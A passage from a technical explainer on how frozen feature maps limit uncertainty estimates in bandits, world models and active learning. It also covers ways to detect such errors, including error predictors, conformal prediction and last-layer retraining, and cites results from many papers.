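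If the features had separated the two contexts from the start, the agent would still have been uncertain about the second arm in B and would have tried it there. The features determine where the agent explores, and that determines which features it can learn. Riquelme and colleagues describe a related problem with approximate posteriors. An agent that keeps choosing one inferior action may end up with a posterior very close to the exact one for the data it collected, but by then its regret is large.

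Random choices can break this loop because they do not depend on the features. If the agent picks an arm at random in 2% of rounds, it will try the second arm in context B about five times in 10,000 rounds. The random tries of that arm in context A lose about 57 in reward, much less than the 200 the agent would lose by never finding out. The network can then learn the difference from those five rewards, though five may be too few. On the wheel bandit with δ = 0.95, an agent using a linear model and no deliberate exploration had a regret score of 103. With 5% random choices, it scored 33, still about three times the regret of Thompson sampling with a well-chosen prior.

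### Uncertainty in imagined experience

Some agents also learn to predict how their environment will change, then train on those predictions. Predicting every pixel of a camera image would be impractical, so the agent compresses each image into a vector called a latent state and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. A model that does this is called a world model, and a sequence of its predictions is a rollout. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) uses an ensemble of world models to guide exploration. Their predictions of what happens next can differ, but they all represent what the agent sees in the same way because they share the encoder that turns images into latent states.

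In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of disagreement reveals errors that build up over a rollout. They used the world model from Dreamer, a family of agents, on four simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot. On each task they trained five agents for a million steps. They also trained five networks to predict the next latent state, without letting this training change the latent states. The disagreement among these networks is a frozen-feature uncertainty, even though each network has several layers.

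For each trained agent, the researchers selected the 10 starting states with the lowest disagreement and the 10 with the highest, and ran imagined 50-step rollouts from each. To measure the real error, they added a decoder that converts latent states into body positions, carried out the same actions in the simulator, and compared the decoded positions with the simulator's.

The error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but the disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In those from unfamiliar states, it started high and quickly fell to the same low level, even as the predicted positions moved further from the real ones. The uncertainty was therefore a useful warning at the start of a rollout but not later, when the predictions were worse.

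Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift towards latent states that were common in training. From those states, each further step is easy to predict, and the five networks make similar predictions. The networks receive no information about whether the latent state still matches the agent's real situation. In two-dimensional plots, rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards the regions that were common in training. In a comparison model that predicted body positions directly, without a learned latent state, unfamiliar starting states led to unstable predictions and high uncertainty. The plots show only selected rollouts, and the researchers present the attractor effect as an observation that still needs a formal explanation.

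The drift also inflated predicted rewards, which were consistently higher in the rollouts than the rewards from carrying out the same actions in the simulator. A trained agent has mostly visited states where it performs well, so familiar latent states tend to be rewarding ones. An agent that learns from such rollouts could come to prefer actions whose benefits exist only in the model.

Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models learn their latent space, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it. But when the model received a real image before each prediction, its reward predictions were accurate, and its errors from unfamiliar starting states shrank over time.

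## What happens when it chooses which examples to label?

People often have far more data than they can afford to label. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to label, to train a good model from fewer labels. It starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. In each round, it scores the pool with the current model, sends the highest-scoring examples to annotators, and retrains the model with the new labels. The standard test is whether this beats labelling the same number of random examples. As with a bandit agent, the data depend on the model's uncertainty, so an error in the features can prevent the algorithm from ever requesting the labels that would reveal it.

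### Scoring examples on frozen features

The simplest scores use the predicted class probabilities. Margin sampling, for instance, picks examples whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the effect for a cat classifier, where people check only the photos that the model classifies with low confidence.

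Class probabilities mix both kinds of uncertainty, and labelling noisy examples may teach the model little. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced BALD, a score for the epistemic part alone. It is the information that an example's label should provide about the weights w:

BALD(x) = H[p(y|x)] − E_w H[p(y|x, w)]

H is entropy, and E_w is an average over the posterior for the weights w. This is the measure of disagreement used earlier for ensembles, with sampled weights in place of ensemble members. When the features are frozen, w contains only the last-layer weights.

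For Bayesian linear regression on frozen features, BALD has a simple form:

BALD(x) = ½ log₂(1 + φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)/σ²)

BALD ranks examples in the same order as the epistemic variance. In the running example, where all the training points have x₁ = x₂, the input (1, −1) scores 3.8 bits with the features (x₁, x₂), and the familiar input (1, 1) scores 0.007 bits. BALD would immediately request the informative label for (1, −1). If φ(x) = x₁, both inputs score 0.007 bits.

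BADGE, from *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), looks for variety as well as uncertainty. It treats the model's most likely class ŷ as the true label and computes how the loss would change with the last-layer weights. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) gives the part of this gradient that belongs to class i as

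gᵢ(x) = (pᵢ(x) − 1[ŷ = i]) φ(x)

where pᵢ(x) is the predicted probability of class i, and 1[ŷ = i] is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. BADGE then picks a batch with k-means++, which draws examples one at a time and favours those far from the ones already drawn. The chance of drawing an example is proportional to its squared distance from the nearest of these.

With two classes, the gradient has length 0.71‖φ(x)‖ when the model gives each class 50%, but only 0.014‖φ(x)‖ when it is 99% confident. The gradients of confident examples therefore all lie close to the origin, and once BADGE has drawn one of these examples, it will rarely draw another in the same batch. The 2019 paper argues that the random draws let BADGE eventually reach a good solution even on a dataset designed to defeat it. But two inputs with the same features also have the same gradient, so BADGE can't favor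 the one that the model gets wrong.

### A group that gets no labels

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 medical images. A rare condition appears in 200 of them, but the features map these to the same direction as 4,800 images of a common condition. The other 5,000 images show 20 further conditions, with 250 images and a separate direction for each. An earlier project supplied 50 labels for the common condition and none for the rest. If α and σ are 1 and the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the epistemic variance along a direction with n labels is 1/(n + 1).

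With 100 labels picked at random, the chance of including the rare condition at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the algorithm always labels the image with the highest epistemic variance, the chance is zero. The variance at the merged spot is already 1/51, so the algorithm uses all 100 labels on the other 20 conditions. Each gets five labels, which reduce its variance from 1 to 1/6, still higher than at the merged spot.

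The algorithm returns to the merged spot only after 1,000 labels, when the other conditions have 50 each. From then on, one label in 21 goes to the merged spot, and one in 25 of those goes to the rare condition. Reaching the rare condition would take roughly another 500 labels on average. Random choice would reach it after about 50 labels.

Even that label would not lead the model to search for more like it, because when the noise level is known, a label that contradicts the model's prediction reduces the variance as much as any other label would.

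If the features had given the rare condition its own direction, the variance in that direction would have started at 1, so the same rule would have used one of its first 21 labels on the rare condition. With 21 random labels, the chance of finding it is only 35%. For a much rarer group that makes up 0.1% of the pool, even 100 random labels have only about a 10% chance of including an example.

### Missed clusters

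A group can also go unlabelled when its features are distinct. *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with three clusters, A, B and C, in order along a line. If the first labels come only from A and B, the classifier puts its boundary between them and assigns C to B's class with high confidence. Margin sampling then keeps choosing points near the boundary and passes over C, even if every point in C has the same class as A. BALD may pass over C too, because nearly all plausible boundaries between A and B put C on B's side.

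Tomanek and colleagues credit the name for this problem, the missed cluster effect, to *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006). In their experiments, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning on Reuters news articles. Schütze and colleagues also found evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias.

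The same researchers tested a partial remedy in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007). They trained linear classifiers for 43 news categories on fixed features based on word counts. For one category, a classifier trained through 200 rounds of ordinary active learning found 54% of the relevant articles, while one trained on all the labels found 77%. Both used the same features, so the 23-percentage-point difference came from readout errors.

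The remedy was to restrict the choice, after 50 rounds, to articles containing at least one of ten words typical of the articles already labelled. In that category, relevant articles were about 15 times as common in the restricted set as in the whole pool, and the share of them found rose by a relative 28%. Across all 43 categories the average gain was only 5.1%, and the smallest categories showed no gain.

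Tomanek and colleagues followed the problem round by round in a system that learned to recognise names of people and cancers in text. People's names made up only 0.6% of the words, and the 20 starting sentences contained no names of either kind. The classifier learned to recognise cancers but stayed confidently wrong about people until more than 4,000 words had been labelled. When the algorithm chose whole sentences instead of single words, this took almost 30,000 words. The delay ended by accident, when the classifier mistook a few people's names for cancers with low confidence. Annotators then labelled those names, and the classifier quickly learned to recognise people.

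In a real biomedical collection, choosing whole sentences to label largely avoided the delay, because rare and common names often appeared together and annotators labelled both. This way of finding a missed group depends on which words share a sentence, so the features can't prevent it. Finding one by accident does depend on the features, because some of the group's members must lie near a boundary, and none do if the whole group is merged with a well-understood one.

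### Choosing labels when no weights fit

Statisticians have worked out what label selection can and can't achieve when the model is misspecified. Sugiyama (2006), in *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression*, studied linear regression on a fixed set of functions of the input, which is mathematically the same as regression on frozen features. The expected squared error on test inputs, apart from noise in the labels, is

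B + V + C

V is the variance of the predictions caused by noisy training labels. B is the squared bias, the gap between the average trained prediction and the best prediction that these features allow. C, the representation error, is the squared gap between that best prediction and the truth. Sugiyama leaves C out of the selection problem because, while the features stay fixed, it does not depend on which inputs have labels.

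Traditional methods assume that the model is correct, so they choose examples to reduce V and ignore B. *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (Bach, 2006) showed that when the model is wrong, this can leave a bias that remains no matter how many labels one collects. The weights converge to the best fit for the chosen examples, which may be a poor fit for the examples the model is later used on.

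The usual correction is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of test inputs and p is the density from which the algorithm draws training inputs. Sugiyama shows that with these weights, the squared bias shrinks as the number of labels grows, provided the misfit is small. Without the weights, the squared bias may not shrink.

In the earlier one-feature model, suppose φ(x) = x₁, the target is x₂, and the two differ on 10% of test inputs. The best slope is 0.8, and C is 0.36. If the algorithm draws half of its training inputs from the mismatched 10%, ordinary regression gives a slope of 0, which adds a squared bias of 0.64. Weighting mismatched points by 0.2 and the others by 1.8 restores the slope to 0.8, which removes the added bias but leaves C at 0.36.

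If the algorithm never picks a mismatched point, however, p is zero there, and weighting can't replace the missing labels. Sugiyama's method requires p to be positive everywhere. Without those labels, the slope is 1, and the average error rises only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.40. The more serious loss is that the labels contain no evidence that the features need x₂, and adding it could have reduced the error to zero.

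Bach also compared selection methods in simulations with two-dimensional data and up to 100 labels. Three common strategies, including labelling the most uncertain point, did worse than random choice and converged to the wrong weights. A method that corrected for how it chose examples did better than random choice. These were small artificial problems, but the results show that uncertainty-based selection can be harmful even for a simple linear model.

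### Errors that people can find

Researchers sometimes call confident errors "unknown unknowns". Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid people to find them in two classifiers that flagged web pages containing hate speech or adult content, so that advertisers could avoid those pages. Workers searched the web for pages that a classifier would get wrong and saw its prediction immediately. They earned up to 50 cents per error, depending partly on how confident the classifier was, with confident errors earning more.

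For comparison, other people checked pages drawn in equal numbers from each band of the classifier's confidence scores. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 9% of these pages and 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. These percentages don't estimate how often the classifiers failed in normal use, because the workers were looking for failures. The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors from the comparison sample were near the decision boundary.

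Attenberg and colleagues then tested whether the confident errors were isolated. They trained a new model to separate offensive from harmless pages using only these misclassified pages. It did well on other such pages, so the errors had learnable patterns. But it did poorly on errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the errors the workers had found. Labelling uncertain pages would therefore have been a poor way to correct the confident errors. The experiment doesn't establish whether the original features failed to distinguish the misclassified pages from harmless ones or the classifier only weighted the features badly.

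### The case for a fixed encoder

Despite these risks, a fixed feature map, or encoder, often works very well for active learning. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) recommends training an encoder on the unlabelled pool, fixing it, and using active learning only for a small prediction model on top. The pool contains unlabelled members of any hidden group, so the encoder may learn to distinguish them from other examples before anyone labels one, which is an advantage over training a whole network on a few dozen labels.

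They also argue that a fixed encoder makes the selection scores more accurate. BALD assumes that the distribution over the model's weights will be updated by Bayes' rule when the label arrives. This is roughly achievable for a small prediction model, but not for a large network retrained by gradient descent. In a test on handwritten digits, four methods for estimating uncertainty about a network's weights were inconsistent in how they split uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. With three of them, much of the uncertainty classed as irreducible after 10 examples had disappeared after 10,000.

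On digits, simple shapes and CIFAR-10, the fixed-encoder models predicted much better than networks trained from scratch on the labelled data alone. A round of active learning on CIFAR-10 took 29 seconds instead of 42 minutes. But BALD did not reliably beat random choice on these features. A score called EPIG did so more consistently. It measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about predictions on inputs x* drawn from the task of interest:

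EPIG(x) = E[H[p(y*|x*)] − H[p(y*|x*, x, y)]]

EPIG is never larger than BALD, because a label can't provide more information about these predictions than about the weights that determine them. EPIG leaves out information about weights that don't matter for the task, but it still depends on the encoder to determine which inputs are similar.

*Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) tested many selection methods with a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, where each method started with labels for 100 random examples and added 100 more per round.

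| Labels | Random | Entropy | BALD | BALD with clustering | DropQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| 400 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| 800 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 85.2 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| 1,600 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 91.4 |

Picking the highest-entropy images was worse than random choice for every number of labels shown, and plain BALD fell behind random choice from 800 labels onward. Both improved greatly when the algorithm shortlisted uncertain images, clustered them by their features, and picked one image per cluster to label. DropQuery, the method Gupte and colleagues proposed, builds its shortlist by randomly deleting some of each image's features and checking whether the predicted class changes. With 200 labels, it was 16.5 percentage points more accurate than random choice.

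This strongly supports using frozen features on tasks where they already separate the classes. But CIFAR-100 has equal numbers of images in each class, and average accuracy would barely change if the classifier misclassified a small group of images within one class. Clustering by features also can't ensure variety in properties that the features have discarded.

Retraining the whole network on very few labels can be worse than leaving it unchanged. *FACT* (2026), which compares ways of adapting a pretrained image network to a small labelled set, reports that full fine-tuning did poorly, particularly when the labelled share of the data was low. Other recent papers keep the encoder fixed for different reasons. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) runs its entire selection loop on stored features for speed, and *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026)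 freezes the encoder so that changing features don't obscure the effect of label choice. Fixing the encoder allows a cleaner comparison of selection methods, but it can't measure what they lose by never correcting the features.

### When updating the encoder helps

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2024) measured that loss in *Feature Alignment*. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 and margin sampling, and trained the whole network on the chosen labels at the end. The table gives the average percentage of labels saved compared with random choice.

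| Features used to choose labels | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 25.2 | 19.9 | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuned every round | 30.3 | 40.2 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Updated when a test suggests it | 34.4 | 32.5 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

Choosing examples with fixed features always beat choosing them at random here, but fine-tuning every round saved more labels. On ImageNet, fine-tuning every round took 97 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for fixed features and 9 hours for occasional updates. The method with occasional updates sometimes also trains its final network differently, so not all of its gain comes from choosing better examples. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 that changed only the features, updating them raised the share of labels saved from 23.6% to 31.4%.

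The fixed-feature model selected examples that the fine-tuned model already classified confidently and correctly, and this waste grew as labels accumulated. It contributed more to the loss than the failure to label confident errors did. When Wen and colleagues replaced some of the selected ImageNet examples with ones that the fixed-feature model got confidently wrong and the fine-tuned model was unsure about, accuracy stayed the same or fell, apparently because many of these examples were very hard to learn.

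These results qualify the blind-spot argument, because confident errors aren't always worth labelling if the goal is average accuracy. But the replacement test included only errors that the fine-tuned model was unsure about, so it would have excluded any group that both models got confidently wrong.

The gap between fixed and updated features matters more when the pool contains a lot of irrelevant material. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2025), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, tested three such pools. One mixed images of two handwritten digits into a large set of clothing pictures, and another mixed five CIFAR-10 classes into CIFAR-100. The third used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs despite many irrelevant differences between patients and scans. They trained an encoder on each pool without labels, then either kept it fixed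 or fine-tuned it on the collected labels every five rounds. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Choice of labels | Digits | CIFAR | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Random | 92.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| Fixed | EPIG | 98.5 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| Updated | Random | 96.2 | 77.1 | 81.7 |
| Updated | EPIG | 99.6 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

On the digits, choosing carefully which examples to label helped more than updating the encoder, but on the X-rays, updating the encoder with labels for randomly chosen examples did better than choosing examples carefully with fixed features. Updating the encoder also led to better choices. In the CIFAR test, 2,215 of the 10,000 labels went to the five relevant classes with the updated encoder, compared with 936 with the fixed encoder and 609 with random choice.

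The effect was much larger with a weaker type of encoder, trained to reconstruct images. On the CIFAR test, EPIG reached 30.5% with the fixed encoder, hardly better than random choice at 27.9%. A version of the encoder that also learned from the labels reached 54.9% with random choice and 59.8% with EPIG. The fixed encoder's features were so poor that the selection method made little difference. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) similarly argues that the quality of a language model's frozen features determines which selection strategies succeed.

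A large performance gap between a linear classifier on frozen features and the fine-tuned network is a warning sign that the features need to change. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the best linear classifier detected abnormal kidneys with an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.840 after fine-tuning. Averaging the features over the scan may have diluted the signal from small lesions, so the encoder may have retained more information than the 0.605 suggests. Even so, choosing better examples to label for that classifier would be a poor substitute for changing its features.

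Both this comparison and updating the encoder need labels from the group in question. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth's fixed encoder was poor at finding the relevant classes, but it found hundreds of examples, enough to start improving the features. Among the 10,000 medical images, the first 100 chosen by uncertainty include none of the rare condition, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the encoder to separate it. Choosing 50 of the 100 at random instead of by uncertainty would give a 64% chance of including at least one example of the condition, but it would halve the labels the selection method could use on the other 20 conditions.

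## How can an error in the feature map be found?

Two inputs with the same φ(x) get the same value from every frozen-feature score, so telling them apart requires information from outside φ(x). That information can come from labels or from another view of the input, such as an earlier layer or a different network.

### Errors on held-out data

The simplest check is to compare predictions with held-out labels. In the example where φ(x) = x₁ and the target x₂ differs from x₁ on 10% of inputs, the mean squared error on held-out data is 0.37. If the noise variance is 0.01, the other 0.36 comes from error in the model. With 100 training points, hardly any of that 0.36 is due to uncertainty about w.

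The noise variance is rarely known, but it can be estimated from repeat labels. If y₁ and y₂ are two independent labels for the same input, ½(y₁ − y₂)² equals the noise variance on average. The labels must be for the same input x, not just inputs with the same φ(x). Two random inputs with x₁ = 1 have different values of x₂ 18% of the time, so the formula gives 0.37 on average for such pairs, and the effect of the missing feature would again be counted as noise.

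This check can show that something is wrong, but not which inputs it affects. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, train a second model to find out. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should measure how much worse a prediction is than the best possible one, which they call the excess risk:

ER(f, x) = E[ℓ(Y, f(x)) | x] − E[ℓ(Y, f*(x)) | x]

Here ℓ is the loss, f is the model and f* is the Bayes predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss at every input. The second term is the aleatoric part. For squared error, the excess risk is (f(x) − f*(x))², so it includes the bias that a posterior variance leaves out. DEUP estimates it in four steps:

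1. Train the main model as usual.
2. Compute its loss on each held-out example.
3. Train an error predictor to estimate that loss from information about the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise, for example from repeat labels. If there is none, use the predicted loss as a cautious substitute.

In the running example, an error predictor that receives both x₁ and x₂ can learn that the excess risk is 0.04 at (1, 1) and 3.24 at (1, −1), while one that receives only φ(x) learns the average, 0.36, for both. Training on real errors therefore corrects the overall level of the estimate, but an error predictor that receives only the same features still can't distinguish the two inputs.

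Lahlou and colleagues illustrate DEUP with a Gaussian process fitted to data at the two ends of an interval. In the gap between them, the true function went well outside the error bars. When they added five more points and refitted the process, its standard deviation was almost zero everywhere, and the new fit gave no sign that the old error bars had been too narrow. DEUP used the first process's errors to learn how large an error to expect at a given variance, which produced more reasonable estimates. But an error predictor that receives only the variance can't distinguish two inputs with the same variance.

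DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction also tests its method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Some of the error predictor's training examples were errors on unfamiliar images, made by versions of the network trained on eight classes and tested on the other two. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss on images of house numbers was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for MC dropout. DEUP and the ensemble had the same AUROC, 0.933, for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

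The error predictor's inputs in this test were a density estimate, the variance of a Gaussian process on learned features, and a marker for whether the example was in the training set. When the researchers gave it the raw image instead, the correlation fell to 0.352, below the 0.378 for the Gaussian process variance alone. An image contains everything the features left out, but the error predictor has to learn which parts matter from a limited number of errors. The original inputs worked better, but they were partly summaries of learned features, so they could lack the same information as those features.

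In another test, networks predicted how strongly pairs of cancer drugs reinforce each other. DEUP's uncertainty correlated 0.47 with the size of the errors, compared with 0.30 for an ensemble of three networks. DEUP was still badly overconfident, since its 68% intervals contained only 36% of the true values, but the ensemble did much worse, with 11%.

### When can an error predictor beat the model's own estimate?

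A classifier's probabilities already imply an estimate of its loss. If it gives a class probability p and the loss is the squared error, it expects a loss of p(1 − p). Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, work out when a second model can do better. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The classifier's own estimate misses the second term. To predict that term, the second model has to use the information it has to find groups of inputs where p is too high or too low on average. A classifier is called multicalibrated if its probabilities are right on average within every group that a given set of tests can pick out. Gollakota and colleagues prove that beating the classifier's own estimate is equivalent to finding a failure of multicalibration.

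Suppose the features merge two kinds of input, A and B. Nine in ten are A and belong to the class, and the rest are B and don't. The classifier gives all of them a probability of 0.9, which implies an expected squared loss of 0.09. The actual loss is 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, which also averages 0.09. An error predictor that receives only φ(x) therefore can't improve on the classifier's estimate, but one that can tell A from B can improve on it a great deal.

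The exception is when p is one half, which makes the factor 1 − 2p zero. If the merged inputs are half cats and half dogs, the squared loss is 0.25 for every animal, so even seeing the whole photograph wouldn't help to predict it. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions, each with this problem at a different value of p. One could also train the second model to predict the label's deviation from p, which would be +0.5 for one animal and −0.5 for the other.

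### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out errors, but to set the width of a prediction interval rather than to predict where errors occur. For 80% intervals, it sorts the absolute errors on n held-out examples and uses the one at position 0.8(n + 1), rounded up, as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction. If a new example comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so the interval contains the target at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds however bad the features are, because it requires no assumption about them.

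However, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. In the running example with 10% mismatched inputs, the errors before noise are 0.2 on matched inputs and 1.8 on mismatched ones. The 80% intervals have a half-width of about 0.32 and contain the target for 89% of the matched inputs and essentially none of the mismatched ones. At 95% coverage, every interval widens to a half-width of 1.8. The intervals are then far too wide for the matched inputs and still miss the target for half of the mismatched ones.

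Coverage can also fail after a shift. If the share of mismatched inputs rises from 10% to 50%, the 80% intervals contain the target only about 44% of the time. Calibrating each group separately would restore the coverage, but that requires knowing which group each input belongs to, and φ(x) doesn't contain that information.

### Refitting the last layer

Once people have found a group of inputs that the model gets wrong, they can test whether the features are at fault by freezing them and fitting a new last layer to data that include enough of that group. If the errors disappear, the features were adequate and the problem was in the old last layer.

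Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this for networks that relied on misleading cues. They trained each network normally, discarded its last layer, and fitted a logistic regression to a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds, for example, the set had as many waterbirds on land as on water. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the group with the lowest accuracy. The last column shows results for Group DRO, which uses group labels to train the whole network to do well on its worst group.

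| Task | Original last layer | Refitted last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

On the two image tasks, most of the worst group's errors were readout errors. The network had learned to recognise the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Refitting the last layer did about as well as training the whole network with group labels, so there was little sign that better features were needed. On the text tasks, many errors remained after the refit. The features could have caused them, but so could noisy labels, since Group DRO didn't remove these errors either.

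These networks had already trained on large general datasets, which might be where the useful features came from. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on artificial images, each with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture. When the second picture was a car or a truck and each digit always appeared with the same vehicle, the network classified by the digit, and refitting the last layer did not recover the vehicle well. When 1% of the training images broke this pattern, the refitted network was nearly as accurate as one trained on the vehicles alone. When the second picture was easier to learn, such as another digit, refitting worked even if no training images broke the pattern.

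### What a failed refit means

A successful refit is strong evidence that the features are adequate for the groups tested, but a failed one has several possible causes. Suppose the target is x₂ and we refit the last layer using 100 labels spread evenly over the four combinations of x₁ and x₂:

- With φ(x) = (x₁, x₂), the errors almost disappear.
- With φ(x) = (x₁, x₂/20), the weight on the second feature reaches about 19.2, close to the 20 it needs, and the prediction at (1, −1) is −0.96. The labels have overcome the poor scaling.
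- With φ(x) = x₁, the best weight is 0, and every prediction is off by 1.

A refit also fails in the earlier example where the target is x₁x₂ and the features are (x₁, x₂). A small nonlinear network on the same features would succeed, so one is worth trying before concluding that the information is gone. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly notes that if switching off misleading inputs to a trained network fails to restore good predictions, a different readout might still recover the missing information.

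Refitting the last layer can also raise accuracy on one group while lowering it on another. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%.

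The average of those two figures rose only from 79% to 82%. On images without a patch, the new last layer was mostly just more likely to call a lesion malignant, and only slightly better at distinguishing malignant from benign lesions. That suggests a fault in the features, though the balanced set had only 60 images per group, and a larger one might have given a better result. Le and colleagues also found features that responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present, and a single weight can't keep the first response while removing the second.

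The balance of the data used for refitting is essential. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why refitting sometimes helped even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected neural collapse, but their networks showed little sign of it after the usual amount of training. Refitting helped mainly because the groups were better balanced, which some methods achieve indirectly by giving more weight to examples the model gets wrong. It gave no improvement when the group proportions were the same as in training. A failed refit on ordinary held-out data is therefore weak evidence against the features, and people need to know, or at least suspect, which groups matter for the test to be useful.

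### Earlier layers

If refitting the last layer fails, refitting at an earlier layer can show whether the later layers lost the information. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on each layer of frozen image networks, using labelled data from the shifted distribution. For residual networks, the best earlier layer beat the final features by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. For vision transformers, the differences on the same three tests were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. Nonlinear classifiers gave similar results, so the residual networks' final features had probably lost some information, rather than just storing it in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

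On Waterbirds, classifiers trained with enough suitable labels reached 94.0% worst-group accuracy using the layer before the final features and 93.9% using the final features. Classifiers trained only on the original, unbalanced data reached 87.1% using the best earlier layer and 79.4% using the final features. An earlier layer can therefore give better predictions even when the final features contain the same information, because a classifier trained on biased data may rely less on the misleading cue at the earlier layer. Uselis and Oh used shifted data to choose the best layer in both cases, so even the second result needed some labels from outside the training distribution.

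Earlier layers are less reliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs when no labels are available. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several pretrained image networks and found that most of the networks detected unfamiliar images best at or near the final layer. Any gains from using a single earlier layer were small and inconsistent. Averaging the scores from a few selected layers helped more, but mainly for caption-trained CLIP networks, and supervised vision transformers hardly benefited. For one CLIP model, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, averaging reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 42% to 31%, although that share rose from 37% to 46% on one of the four test sets.

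The best layer also depends on how the images have changed. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found early layers promising for covariate shifts, such as a change in image quality, because they respond to edges and simple textures. But the layer with the strongest response varied from shift to shift, and some layers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images well scored the unfamiliar ones as more familiar. A user who doesn't know what shift to expect can't tell in advance which layer to use or whether to treat a high or a low score as a warning.

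One response is to train a small model to combine the layers. In *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Uncertainty Quantification*, Bala, Chauhan and Sethi (2026) trained one on several layers of a frozen network that classifies breast tissue, using noisy copies of the training images as examples of uncertainty. It detected images of skin lesions with an AUROC of up to 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the original network's best score. Using one layer instead of several lowered the AUROC by up to 8 percentage points. For another set of breast-tissue images, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 depending on which of four uncertainty measures they computed from the same model. The gains therefore depend on the choice of measure, which users would have to make without seeing the test data. The researchers did not compare the model with a deep ensemble.

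### A second model

A network trained on different data may keep a distinction that the first network lost at every layer. The members of a deep ensemble usually share their training data, so they are more likely to lose the same distinctions. Based on Gollakota and colleagues' theory, one can test for a lost distinction by giving the second network's features to an error predictor and checking whether it predicts the first network's loss better. The extra information can also come from people or records. In their example, a hospital uses an X-ray classifier built elsewhere, and the hospital's doctors' notes or patient histories may reveal groups for which the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

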